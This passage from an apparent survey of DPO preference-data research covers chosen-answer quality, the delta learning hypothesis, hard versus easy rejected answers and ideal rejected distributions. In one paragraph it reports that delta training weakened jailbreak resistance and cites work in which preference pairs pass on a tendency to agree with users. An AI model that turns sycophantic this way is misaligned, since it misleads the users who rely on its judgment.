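With the worst answer rejected, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on average. With the best answer chosen, changing the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on average. The paper reports no steady trend on the rejected side, but on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval rose each time the rejected answer got worse. Results on the 4,603 Open Assistant prompts fit the paper's interpretation better. Choosing the best answer instead of the low one added 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while rejecting the worst answer instead of the high one added only 1.3, with no steady trend in between.

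These two comparisons are not symmetrical, because a better chosen answer also widens the gap if the rejected answer stays the same. The researchers therefore built more data sets that each changed mainly one quantity. Scores here are on the Skywork model's own scale, where the averages are negative.

| What changed | From | To | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen score, with a gap of about 3.5 | −5.15 | −2.98 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
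| Chosen score, with a gap of about 1.4 | −6.59 | −3.56 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Gap, with a chosen score of −2.98 | 1.92 | 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Gap, with a chosen score of −3.56 | 1.34 | 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Each extra point in the chosen answer's quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points, while each extra point in the gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. This is the best evidence for the paper's position. But the smallest average gap was 1.34, so the experiment can't show how quickly learning fails as the gap approaches zero.

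The researchers also mixed in on-policy rejected answers. With high-scoring chosen answers, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 34.5% to 39.4%. With low-scoring chosen answers, the result rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The researchers conclude that on-policy data cannot make up for poor chosen answers. Yet the 4.9-point gain is larger than any from changing the quality tier of the rejected answers, so the source of those answers can matter even when their scores have little effect.

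### Learning from answers below the model's own level

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on some natural pairs lifts a model past the level of the chosen answers. In these pairs, the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it doesn't help.

Their simplest test defines quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

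| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Every answer in the "3 over 2" data had fewer headings than the model's usual output, yet DPO on this data multiplied the number of headings in the model's output by almost 14. This contradicts the idea that chosen answers set a ceiling on what the model learns. Training on control pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, which rules out a general effect of DPO.

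The result also shows a danger of training on pairs. They taught the model that more headings are better, but not how many are enough, and it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. If a developer had wanted three headings per answer, imitation would have come much closer. This matters less for most kinds of quality, since an answer can hardly be too correct. But adding length, caution or formatting makes an answer worse beyond some point, and a pair contains no information about where that point is.

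Geng and colleagues tested whether a model can improve when the chosen answers are no better than what it already writes. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, always taking the most likely next token, and paired its answers with those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is too small to prove much alone, so the 1.1-point difference between training on the original and reversed pairs is better evidence.

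The result was similar with answers from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, which the team filtered to remove answers from any model near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training the 8B model to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Matching a much more expensive recipe

In the large-scale test, Geng and colleagues tried to match Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. Its preference data consist of answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4o. They kept the prompts but used the 3B-over-1.5B pairs described earlier, from the Qwen 2.5 family. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation, and judging cost roughly $10,000 less. The chosen answers averaged 3.98 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, compared with 4.44 in the original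 data.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of chosen answers' source | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

Qwen 3B scored above the starting model on seven of the 11 benchmarks in the averages, including competition mathematics, where it scored 63.1 against 31.2. Part of the benefit could therefore come from chosen answers that were better than the starting model's own. This explanation fits the instruction-following results less well, because Qwen 3B scored 64.0 on IFEval, below the starting model's 71.3, yet the trained model reached 78.6. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are the clearest test overall, because the 1.5B model beat the starting model only on competition mathematics. These pairs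 still added 2.1 points, but that is much less than the 6.2 from the 3B model's answers.

The result does not depend on using model size to choose the preferred answer. When GPT-4o relabelled the answers from the 3B and 1.5B models, its labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on these labels gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also matched the original preference data for a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. But pairs from a single combination of models underperformed in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

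Training on a delta can also make a model worse in some respects. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, the model's average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is that the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell with the Llama pairs, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model is more resistant than the smaller one. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related side effect, in which pairs with neutral content pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

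### How large a gap, and how good a chosen answer?

To find out how large the quality gap, or delta, needs to be, Geng and colleagues built a data set from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded 10,000 answers from each model. Performance after DPO rose with the average delta until the delta reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

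Two data sets made the model worse than before training. Both took their chosen answers from the 72B model and their rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. The researchers suggest that when even the rejected answers are far better than the student's own, making them less likely suppresses good behaviour. This would be a harmful case of the joint fall described in the previous section.

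The researchers then grouped the data sets by the source of the chosen answers and took the best result in each group. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model gave a clearly smaller gain than the rest. From the 3B model upwards, where the source roughly equals the starting model, better chosen answers added little. This levelling-off is probably real, because the best 72B result was picked from six data sets and the best 3B result from only two, which should have favoured the larger model. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it kept improving with their quality. Even so, imitating the 72B model's answers helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model.

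### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. A vector θ describes each classifier, and θ* describes the correct one. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a classifier's error rate is the angle between its vector and θ*, divided by 180 degrees.

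Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the label of the more accurate teacher, θ_c, over that of the less accurate one, θ_r. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The part of v that points along θ* equals α_c − α_r, where α is the cosine of the angle between a teacher and θ*. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however poor both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' mistakes, and it does the most harm if it lines up with the student's own. The student can improve if

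$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_v\rangle,$$

where α₀ is the student's cosine with θ*, and e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's normalised vector and of v that are perpendicular to θ*. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated mistakes are almost perpendicular to each other, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to help.

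The guarantee covers the direction of change but puts little constraint on its size. In this example, if the mistakes of all three models are exactly perpendicular, training that stops at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80.0% to 80.2%. If training continues without limit, the student's vector turns towards v and its accuracy falls to 57%, below that of either teacher. The proof therefore explains how weak answers can help and why training on them has to stop early, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points. Shared mistakes might account for some of the difference. Two models from the same family probably make many of the same errors, and these would cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other, leaving a cleaner signal.

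### Tests on reasoning

*Decomposing the Delta* applies the hypothesis to Nemotron-8B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. The training prompts were mathematics problems. One set of pairs took its chosen answers from the reasoning model s1-7B and its rejected answers from the smaller s1-3B, without checking whether any were correct. The other set paired correct with incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. DPO gave similar gains with both sets. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers improved Nemotron-8B when they came from DeepSeek-R1 and made it worse when they came from s1-7B.

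The researchers next kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science questions and programming problems rose steadily. The researchers suggest that the model was already too good at mathematics to gain much more. A judge also rated the reasoning in each answer from 1 to 5. The average difference between chosen and rejected answers in step coherence (how well each step follows from the one before) grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to about 2 with the strongest models.

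This experiment can't show which position is right, because replacing the chosen model both improves the chosen answer and widens the gap. An experiment that separates the two effects would also have to replace the rejected model, to keep the gap constant.

To test the effect of correctness, the researchers also had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 problems, then trained Nemotron-8B on pairs with all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Before this training, Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics.

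- Correct answers chosen over incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%.
- Incorrect answers chosen over other incorrect ones gave the lowest, 71.9%.
- Correct over correct, and incorrect over correct, fell between these two.

The paper concludes that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That could explain the gains from pairs with equal correctness, but it is less convincing for pairs that put an incorrect answer above a correct one, since correct solutions presumably tend to have better reasoning too. In the self-over-weaker test by Geng and colleagues, reversing the order within pairs made the model worse. Some of the gain in this paper may instead come from training on any reasoning text of this kind. A control with randomly ordered pairs would show how much.

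The paper also tested whether a few pairs with a large difference in quality can replace a full data set. From pairs that favored s1-32B's answers over s1-3B's, the researchers kept those with the largest difference on one aspect of reasoning. With 5,000 such pairs, accuracy on hard mathematics problems came within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. Selecting by step coherence was most consistently the best method. Because additional pairs brought less and less benefit, 5,000 random pairs might have come close too. That comparison is needed before crediting the result to the selection method.

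### How Olmo 3 used delta pairs

*Olmo 3* used delta pairs after imitation had stopped helping. For its reasoning model, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. With DPO, the score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

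The chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the model in training, yet supervised fine-tuning on them still made that model worse. The team suspects that the answers were worse than the reasoning examples the model had already learned from. If so, a generator's benchmark score is a poor guide to whether its answers are worth imitating. The result also limits the equivalence between DPO and supervised fine-tuning, since the two had opposite effects here with the same chosen answers.

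For its non-reasoning model, the team changed the data step by step. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer answer models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 57.6 |
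| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

Better answer models alone brought no gain, and the team believes this is because the chosen and rejected answers had become almost equally good. Adding weak models and rejecting the worst answer then gained 2.0 points. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports a similar gain of 2.3 points from a worse rejected answer on UltraFeedback, although the benchmarks differ. The two teams mainly disagree about how much an effect of this size matters. The jump in the last row is less general than it looks, because about two-thirds of the gain over Qwen pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BigBench-Hard.

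Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while a mathematics score was still rising. The team therefore tuned the amount of data along with the learning rate. This fits the logistic-regression result that training on a delta has to stop early enough.

The training set-up can also determine whether such pairs help. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, DPO made the model less accurate. It helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over those parts. They had configured these mechanisms for earlier stages, which used higher learning rates. The same recipe had not caused this problem in an ordinary model.

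### Where the positions conflict and where they don't

Both sides find that learning needs some gap between the chosen and rejected answers, that widening the gap further brings little, and that poor chosen answers limit the gain. They disagree on whether a model can surpass its chosen answers. Experiments by Geng and colleagues are direct counterexamples to the claim that it cannot.

The two papers also seem to conflict on whether better chosen answers keep helping. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports large gains all the way up to the best answers, whereas Geng and colleagues find that the gains level off once the chosen answers are about as good as the student's own. One possible reason is that the lower quality tiers were worse than what the student could write, so that moving from them to the best answers would cross the student's level. UltraFeedback does contain many answers from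 weak models, enough for a whole data set of them. Checking this explanation would require scoring the student's own answers with the same reward model.

The effect of chosen quality also depends on the benchmark, and it was largest on AlpacaEval 2. Even there, excellent chosen answers were not strictly necessary. Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 36.1% with answers from Qwen 3B and 36.5% with the best of the five UltraFeedback answers. The Qwen 3B run used about six times as many prompts, which may have made up for the lower quality of its answers.

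The strength of the starting model affects how much imitation can add. For Tülu-3-8B-SFT, supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers produced almost all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, which had already learned from better examples, only the contrast between chosen and rejected answers helped.

In best-of-n selection from a model's own samples, the chosen answer is one the model can already write and is usually better than its typical answer, so it should pass the quality threshold automatically. Xiao and colleagues' runs with 400 samples, described earlier, are consistent with this. A slightly less extreme chosen answer made little difference as long as the rejected answer was average or somewhat worse, while pairs of two high-scoring answers did badly. Within such a pool, a developer therefore gains more from avoiding pairs of two good answers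 than from searching for an even better chosen one. But a stronger model's answers may be worth their cost for teaching skills that none of the samples show, as Tsai and colleagues' results with GPT-4o answers suggest.

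## Are hard or easy rejected answers more useful?

Whether hard or easy rejected answers are more useful depends on what makes them hard. In small mathematics models, rejected solutions with a localised mistake worked better than wrong solutions picked at random. In larger experiments on code and mathematics, errors the model was likely to make itself worked worse than errors from smaller models. These findings can both be true because a solution with a localised mistake is not necessarily one the model would be likely to write.

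### Four meanings of "hard"

Researchers use "hard negative" for at least four properties of a rejected answer, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them.

| Meaning | Property of the rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Close in score | The scorer rates it almost as high as the chosen answer |
| Likely | The model in training, or its reference model, gives it a high probability |
| Similar in wording | It shares most of its text with the chosen answer |
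| Wrong by one step | Its reasoning is sound except in one place |

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer is worded almost like the correct one but scores much lower. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program is `max(xs)`. The program `min(xs)` differs by one word but fails almost every test. Another wrong program, `max(0, max(xs))`, turns negative results into zero. It passes every test in which the list contains a positive number, so a scorer that counts passed tests may rate it almost as high as the correct program. Neither the similarity in wording nor the test score determines which of the two mistakes a given model is more likely to make.

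### The argument from contrastive learning

The case for hard negatives comes largely from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. A typical loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

where s⁺ is the network's similarity score for an item and its true match, and sᵢ is the score for the item and its i-th negative. The push on each negative is proportional to its share of the denominator. If the match scores 2, a single negative that scores 1 gets a push of 0.27, and one that scores −3 gets a push of 0.007. Easy negatives therefore teach the network almost nothing.

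Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* that a useful negative must really be different from the item it is compared with, but that the network must currently represent it as similar. These conditions conflict when the data is unlabelled, because the most similar items are also the most likely to be true matches. Their method therefore lets the user set how hard the negatives are. They also cite Schroff and colleagues (2015), who found some negatives too hard and used "semi-hard" ones instead.

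The argument is weaker for DPO, which gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, however likely the rejected answer is. False negatives are just as much of a problem, though, because the scorer is more likely to put two answers in the wrong order when their scores are nearly the same.

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) makes the same recommendation for a different reason. The gradient of its loss contains an average over possible answers, weighted by their probability under the model. A few samples estimate this average best when they are high-probability answers, so the paper favours rejected answers with high estimated rewards. This argument is about estimating the average accurately, and it assumes that the estimated rewards are sound.

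In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested rejected answers that are close in score. They generated 100 answers per prompt for two human preference datasets, scored them with a reward model, and drew one rejected answer with probability proportional to exp(γ × score). A positive γ favours high-scoring answers, and a negative γ favours low-scoring ones. Their DPO baseline paired the most preferred answer with the least preferred.

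On a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness, the new method raised the average implicit margin from 0.35 to 2.72. A language-model judge preferred its answers in 59% of comparisons and the baseline's in 14%, and the rest were ties. But an independent reward model gave both almost the same average score, 0.430 and 0.431. On a second data set, about safety, the average score fell from 0.417 to 0.407.

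These results are weak evidence for hard negatives because Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training. The model saw mostly low-scoring rejected answers first and high-scoring ones last, so the gain could come from the easy-to-hard order. Their loss, as written, also multiplies the rejected answer's term by the number of rejected candidates, which would widen the implicit margin even with ordinary pairs.

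### Near misses in mathematics

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, used an automatic checker to find solutions that go wrong in only a few places. The checker compares each solution with a reference solution and scores six kinds of error: step content, missing or extra steps, step order, contradictions, algebra and arithmetic, and the final answer. A weighted sum of these scores, called wrongness, ranges from 0 to 1.

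The researchers started with about 600,000 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They removed broken, flawless and hopeless ones, then looked for rejected answers with wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear structural or logical flaw. About 10,000 pairs remained.

In one of the paper's examples, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly finds the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20. The paper's weights give this solution a wrongness score of 0.37. A solution with a wrong final answer and no other detected flaw would score 0.25, too low to be selected. The method therefore selects moderately flawed solutions and leaves out the closest misses, much like selecting "semi-hard" examples in contrastive learning.

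The baseline used random pairs from the same pool, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. The table shows accuracy for three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH (a set of competition problems) and GSM8K.

| Starting model | MATH, before DPO | MATH, random pairs | MATH, near misses | GSM8K, before DPO | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction-tuned | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
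| Fine-tuned by the researchers | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Specialised for mathematics | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Near misses beat random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points in all six comparisons. The standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 0.7, so the gains are unlikely to be noise.

The cause of the gains is harder to identify, because the method changed the weights of the pairs as well as their selection. Each pair's raw weight is the sum of the wrongness, the model's lack of confidence in the final answer, and a term for how surprising the model finds the text. Lack of confidence therefore raises a pair's weight, even though the selection rule favors mistakes that the model makes confidently. But the weighting was mild. A pair with twice the average raw weight counted only 1.3 times as much as an average pair, and no pair counted less than 0.7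 times as much. Selection therefore probably explains most of the gain.

Selection also changed the chosen answers. In the near-miss pairs, they tended to be coherent solutions, while in the baseline they could be any solution with the right final answer, even one reached by faulty reasoning. Lu and colleagues blame such unreliable labels for the baseline's losses on MATH. Cleaner pairs could therefore account for much of the improvement, whether or not the rejected answers were hard. Separating the two effects would require pairing the same coherent chosen answers with plainly wrong solutions.

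### Errors from smaller models

Cai and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and found that a model's own errors make poor rejected answers. They studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters first imitated GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems. The students then trained with DPO (β = 0.1) for one pass over 24,248 other problems. Each chosen answer was a new GPT-4o solution that passed the tests, and each rejected answer failed at least one test.

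For each student, only the source of the rejected answers changed. These answers came from the student after imitation (which is also the reference model), from the original model of the same size before imitation, or from a smaller model. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four sampled answers to each. The ranges cover all the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

| Student | After imitation | More imitation, no rejected answers | Student's own errors | Original model's errors | Smaller models' errors |
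|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller model, rejected answers from the smaller model worked better than those from either same-size source. At three of the four sizes, using the student's own errors as rejected answers was worse than using no rejected answers, and the 7B and 14B students performed worse than before DPO. On code, errors from small Llama models also worked better than same-size errors, so the effect does not depend on a shared model family. The researchers estimate that smaller models also cut the computation for generating rejected answers by a factor of 2 to 108.

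The advantage was less consistent on other tests. Averaged over four outside coding benchmarks, the 32B student scored 52.8 with errors from the 0.5B model and 53.9 with errors from the original 32B model. In mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 supplied the chosen answers, students up to 32B scored higher on MATH-500 with errors from any smaller Qwen model than with errors from same-size sources. The 72B student scored slightly lower with errors from three of the four smaller Qwen models than with its own. Only errors from the 32B model gave it a clearly higher score, 92.7 against 91.8. The tables give one result per setting, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

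Cai and colleagues also replaced the original 14B model's errors, in stages, with errors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The 14B student's accuracy on code rose at each stage.

| Share of small-model errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 |
| 25% | 61.58 |
| 50% | 62.04 |
| 75% | 62.67 |
| 100% | 63.28 |

More than half of the gain came with the first quarter, so a developer could get much of the benefit from a mixture.

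### What the smaller models' answers contribute

The researchers tested which part of the rejected answers matters by taking the best small source for each student and degrading its answers in stages. First they moved each rejected program to a different problem, renamed its function to match, and kept it only if it failed the new problem's tests. Then they shuffled the words and symbols in these programs. As a control, they used gibberish of the same length.

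| Student | More imitation only | Gibberish | Moved and shuffled | Moved to other problems | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Using gibberish as the rejected answers added at most 0.24 points over further imitation at three model sizes and about 1 point at 7B. Rejected programs written for a different problem kept more than half of the full gain at every size, and even shuffled programs beat gibberish. So the students were not mainly learning to correct particular mistakes on particular problems, although pairing each rejected program with its own problem still added 1.2 points for the 72B student.

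The students may instead have been learning to avoid the vocabulary and habits that distinguish small models' code from GPT-4o's. When answers are drawn independently, preference pairs teach the log ratio between the chosen and the rejected source. A student that already imitates GPT-4o probably makes its errors in GPT-4o's style, so those errors would show little of the difference between small models' code and GPT-4o's.

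The researchers also directly tested the effect of likelihood on the 14B student. Each source model generated eight answers per problem. From these, the researchers picked one answer with a low average log-probability per token under the reference model, one with a high average, and one at random. They kept a problem only if all three answers passed the same share of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. This held the severity of the errors roughly constant.

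| Source of rejected answers | Unlikely | Random | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (same size) | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Unlikely rejected answers beat likely ones for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. This is the clearest evidence that rejected answers can be too hard, meaning too likely.

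However, likelihood does not explain the largest drop in the table, between the 7B and 14B sources. Among the random picks, the 7B model's errors were slightly more likely under the reference model than the 14B model's, with average log-probabilities per token of −0.24 and −0.26, yet they produced a student that was 2.7 points better. Even the likely picks from the 7B model beat the unlikely picks from the 14B model. Something else must make the 14B model a poor source. The student started as a copy of it and presumably still shares much of its good behavior, so training against its errors may weaken some of that behavior too. Cai and colleagues did not test this.

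### A linear model of a useful rejected answer

Cai and colleagues explain their results with a simplified version of DPO, which works in five steps:

1. Every answer y has a fixed list of numbers, its features φ(y). Training adjusts a single vector v, and the log-probability of an answer changes by v·φ(y), minus a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt.
2. Each pair moves v along φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻), and all pairs start with the same weight.
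3. Let û be the direction in which a small change of v raises the success rate fastest. A rejected answer is useful if its pair moves v along û.
4. The chosen answers are the same for every source, so two sources differ at first only in the average features of their rejected answers. The net transfer of a source measures this difference against a comparison source with average features φ̄₀:

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat u\cdot(\bar\phi_0-\phi(y^-))\,\big]$$

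5. After training with total step size τ, the success rate exceeds that of the comparison source by at least Aτκ − Bτ², where A and B are constants.

The `max` example needs two features. The first is 1 for a program that picks the maximum and −1 for one that picks the minimum. The second is 1 if the program adds the false lower limit of zero and 0 otherwise. The correct program is (1, 0), `min(xs)` is (−1, 0) and `max(0, max(xs))` is (1, 1). Rejecting `min(xs)` moves v along (2, 0), which strengthens the choice of the maximum. Rejecting `max(0, max(xs))` moves v along (0, −1), which only discourages the false limit, because both programs pick the maximum and so the first feature cancels.

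The near miss is the better rejected answer here only if teaching the student to drop the false limit would raise its success rate more than twice as fast as teaching it to choose the maximum. That may be true of a student that already picks the maximum reliably but often adds the limit. A student that still confuses the two functions would gain more from the cruder error. So a rejected answer isn't useful just because it is close to the correct one.

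The model has several limits:

- Nobody can read û or κ off a real network, so the theory cannot rank sources before training.
- The features stay fixed, while those of a real network change as it learns.
- The guarantee holds only for small training steps, because the error term grows with τ².
- The model does not imply that unlikely rejected answers are better. The researchers have to assume that likely ones offer less useful contrast, and then test it.
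- To first order, the effect of a mixture should be a straight line, but the 14B student got half of its gain from the first quarter.

The researchers also checked several training statistics, including how strongly training pushed against the rejected answers and the final implicit margin. None consistently reproduced the ranking of the sources.

### Does suppressing unlikely answers teach anything?

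The softmax example given earlier seems to contradict these results, because pushing down an unlikely option there mainly strengthened the model's favourite. Measuring how unlikely the rejected answers are resolves part of the conflict. Under the 14B student's reference model, the geometric mean token probability is about 0.92 in the student's own errors and 0.68 in the 0.5B model's errors. The 0.5B model's errors are less likely, but the student could still plausibly write them. The softmax argument applies best to gibberish, which training suppressed more strongly than any real program, with little benefit.

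Strengthening a model's favourite answer can also be useful if that answer is usually right. The researchers report what happened to the 14B student's favourite answer, which they got by taking the most likely token at every step.

| Training of the 14B student | Favourite answer correct | Average of four samples | At least one of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.7 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
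| DPO against its own errors | 63.3 | 58.2 | 73.7 |
| DPO against the 3B model's errors | 64.3 | 62.6 | 74.0 |

Using the student's own errors as rejected answers made its most likely answer more accurate but its sampled answers less accurate. This fits the softmax example, in which pushing down likely options spreads their probability over many others. At all four sizes, the gap between the two accuracies widened, to between 2.7 and 5.9 points. When the rejected answers came from the best small source, the gap was at most 2.0 points.

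Part of the smaller models' advantage comes from avoiding this spread. When the students gave only their most likely answer, the best small source led the better same-size source by 0.3 to 1.6 points, instead of 1.7 to 4.0. A developer who never samples at random would therefore gain less from switching to small-model errors.

The near-miss results can also be reconciled with those of Cai and colleagues. Lu and colleagues selected rejected solutions from a different, larger model, so a solution with one wrong step could still contain text that the 1.5B student rarely writes. Neither team compared near misses with gross errors while holding likelihood constant. An experiment that varied error size and likelihood separately, with the same chosen answers throughout, would show whether a single wrong step is useful in itself.

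One earlier finding is harder to reconcile with these results. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that adding rejected answers sampled from the model being trained raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. That model had not first learned to imitate the source of the chosen answers, so its own answers probably still differed from the chosen ones in many useful ways. The task was also open-ended conversation, where a rejected answer need not contain an error.

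### An ideal distribution for rejected answers

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, treat the choice as a mathematical problem. They note that some researchers want a strong contrast between the two answers while others want a fine distinction, and they ask which rejected answers would lead DPO to a given target policy π*. If the chosen answers are random samples from the reference model, the solution is

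$$\pi_{\text{rej}}(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

The formula follows from the optimum of DPO given earlier when the chosen answers come from the reference model and the result is π*. Compared with samples from the reference model, the rejected answers should include more of those that the target policy makes less likely and fewer of those it makes more likely. Won and colleagues prove that no other distribution of rejected answers leads to the same target under these conditions.

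In an invented case with three possible answers, the target shifts probability from the worst answer to the best.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ideal rejected answers, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Ideal rejected answers, β = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

At β = 0.1, the ideal rejected answers are almost ordinary samples from the reference model, and the best answer is rejected nearly as often as it is chosen. When paired with the worst answer, it would be chosen only 54% of the time. DPO would amplify this slight preference into the large shift that the target requires, but would need very many pairs to detect it.

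For any source of chosen answers, the same algebra gives an ideal rejected distribution equal to the chosen distribution multiplied by (π_ref/π*)^β. When β is small and the target π* is close to the reference model π_ref, the chosen and rejected distributions should overlap heavily, but best-against-worst selection pushes them apart.

The formula is more useful for understanding DPO than for building preference data, because it contains the target policy, which a developer does not have before training. It also assumes unlimited data and does not predict how fast a model learns. Won and colleagues confirmed it in a synthetic test with 32 possible answers, where DPO came closer to the target than four other losses. They did not use it to generate rejected answers for a language model.

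## How large should the score margin be?

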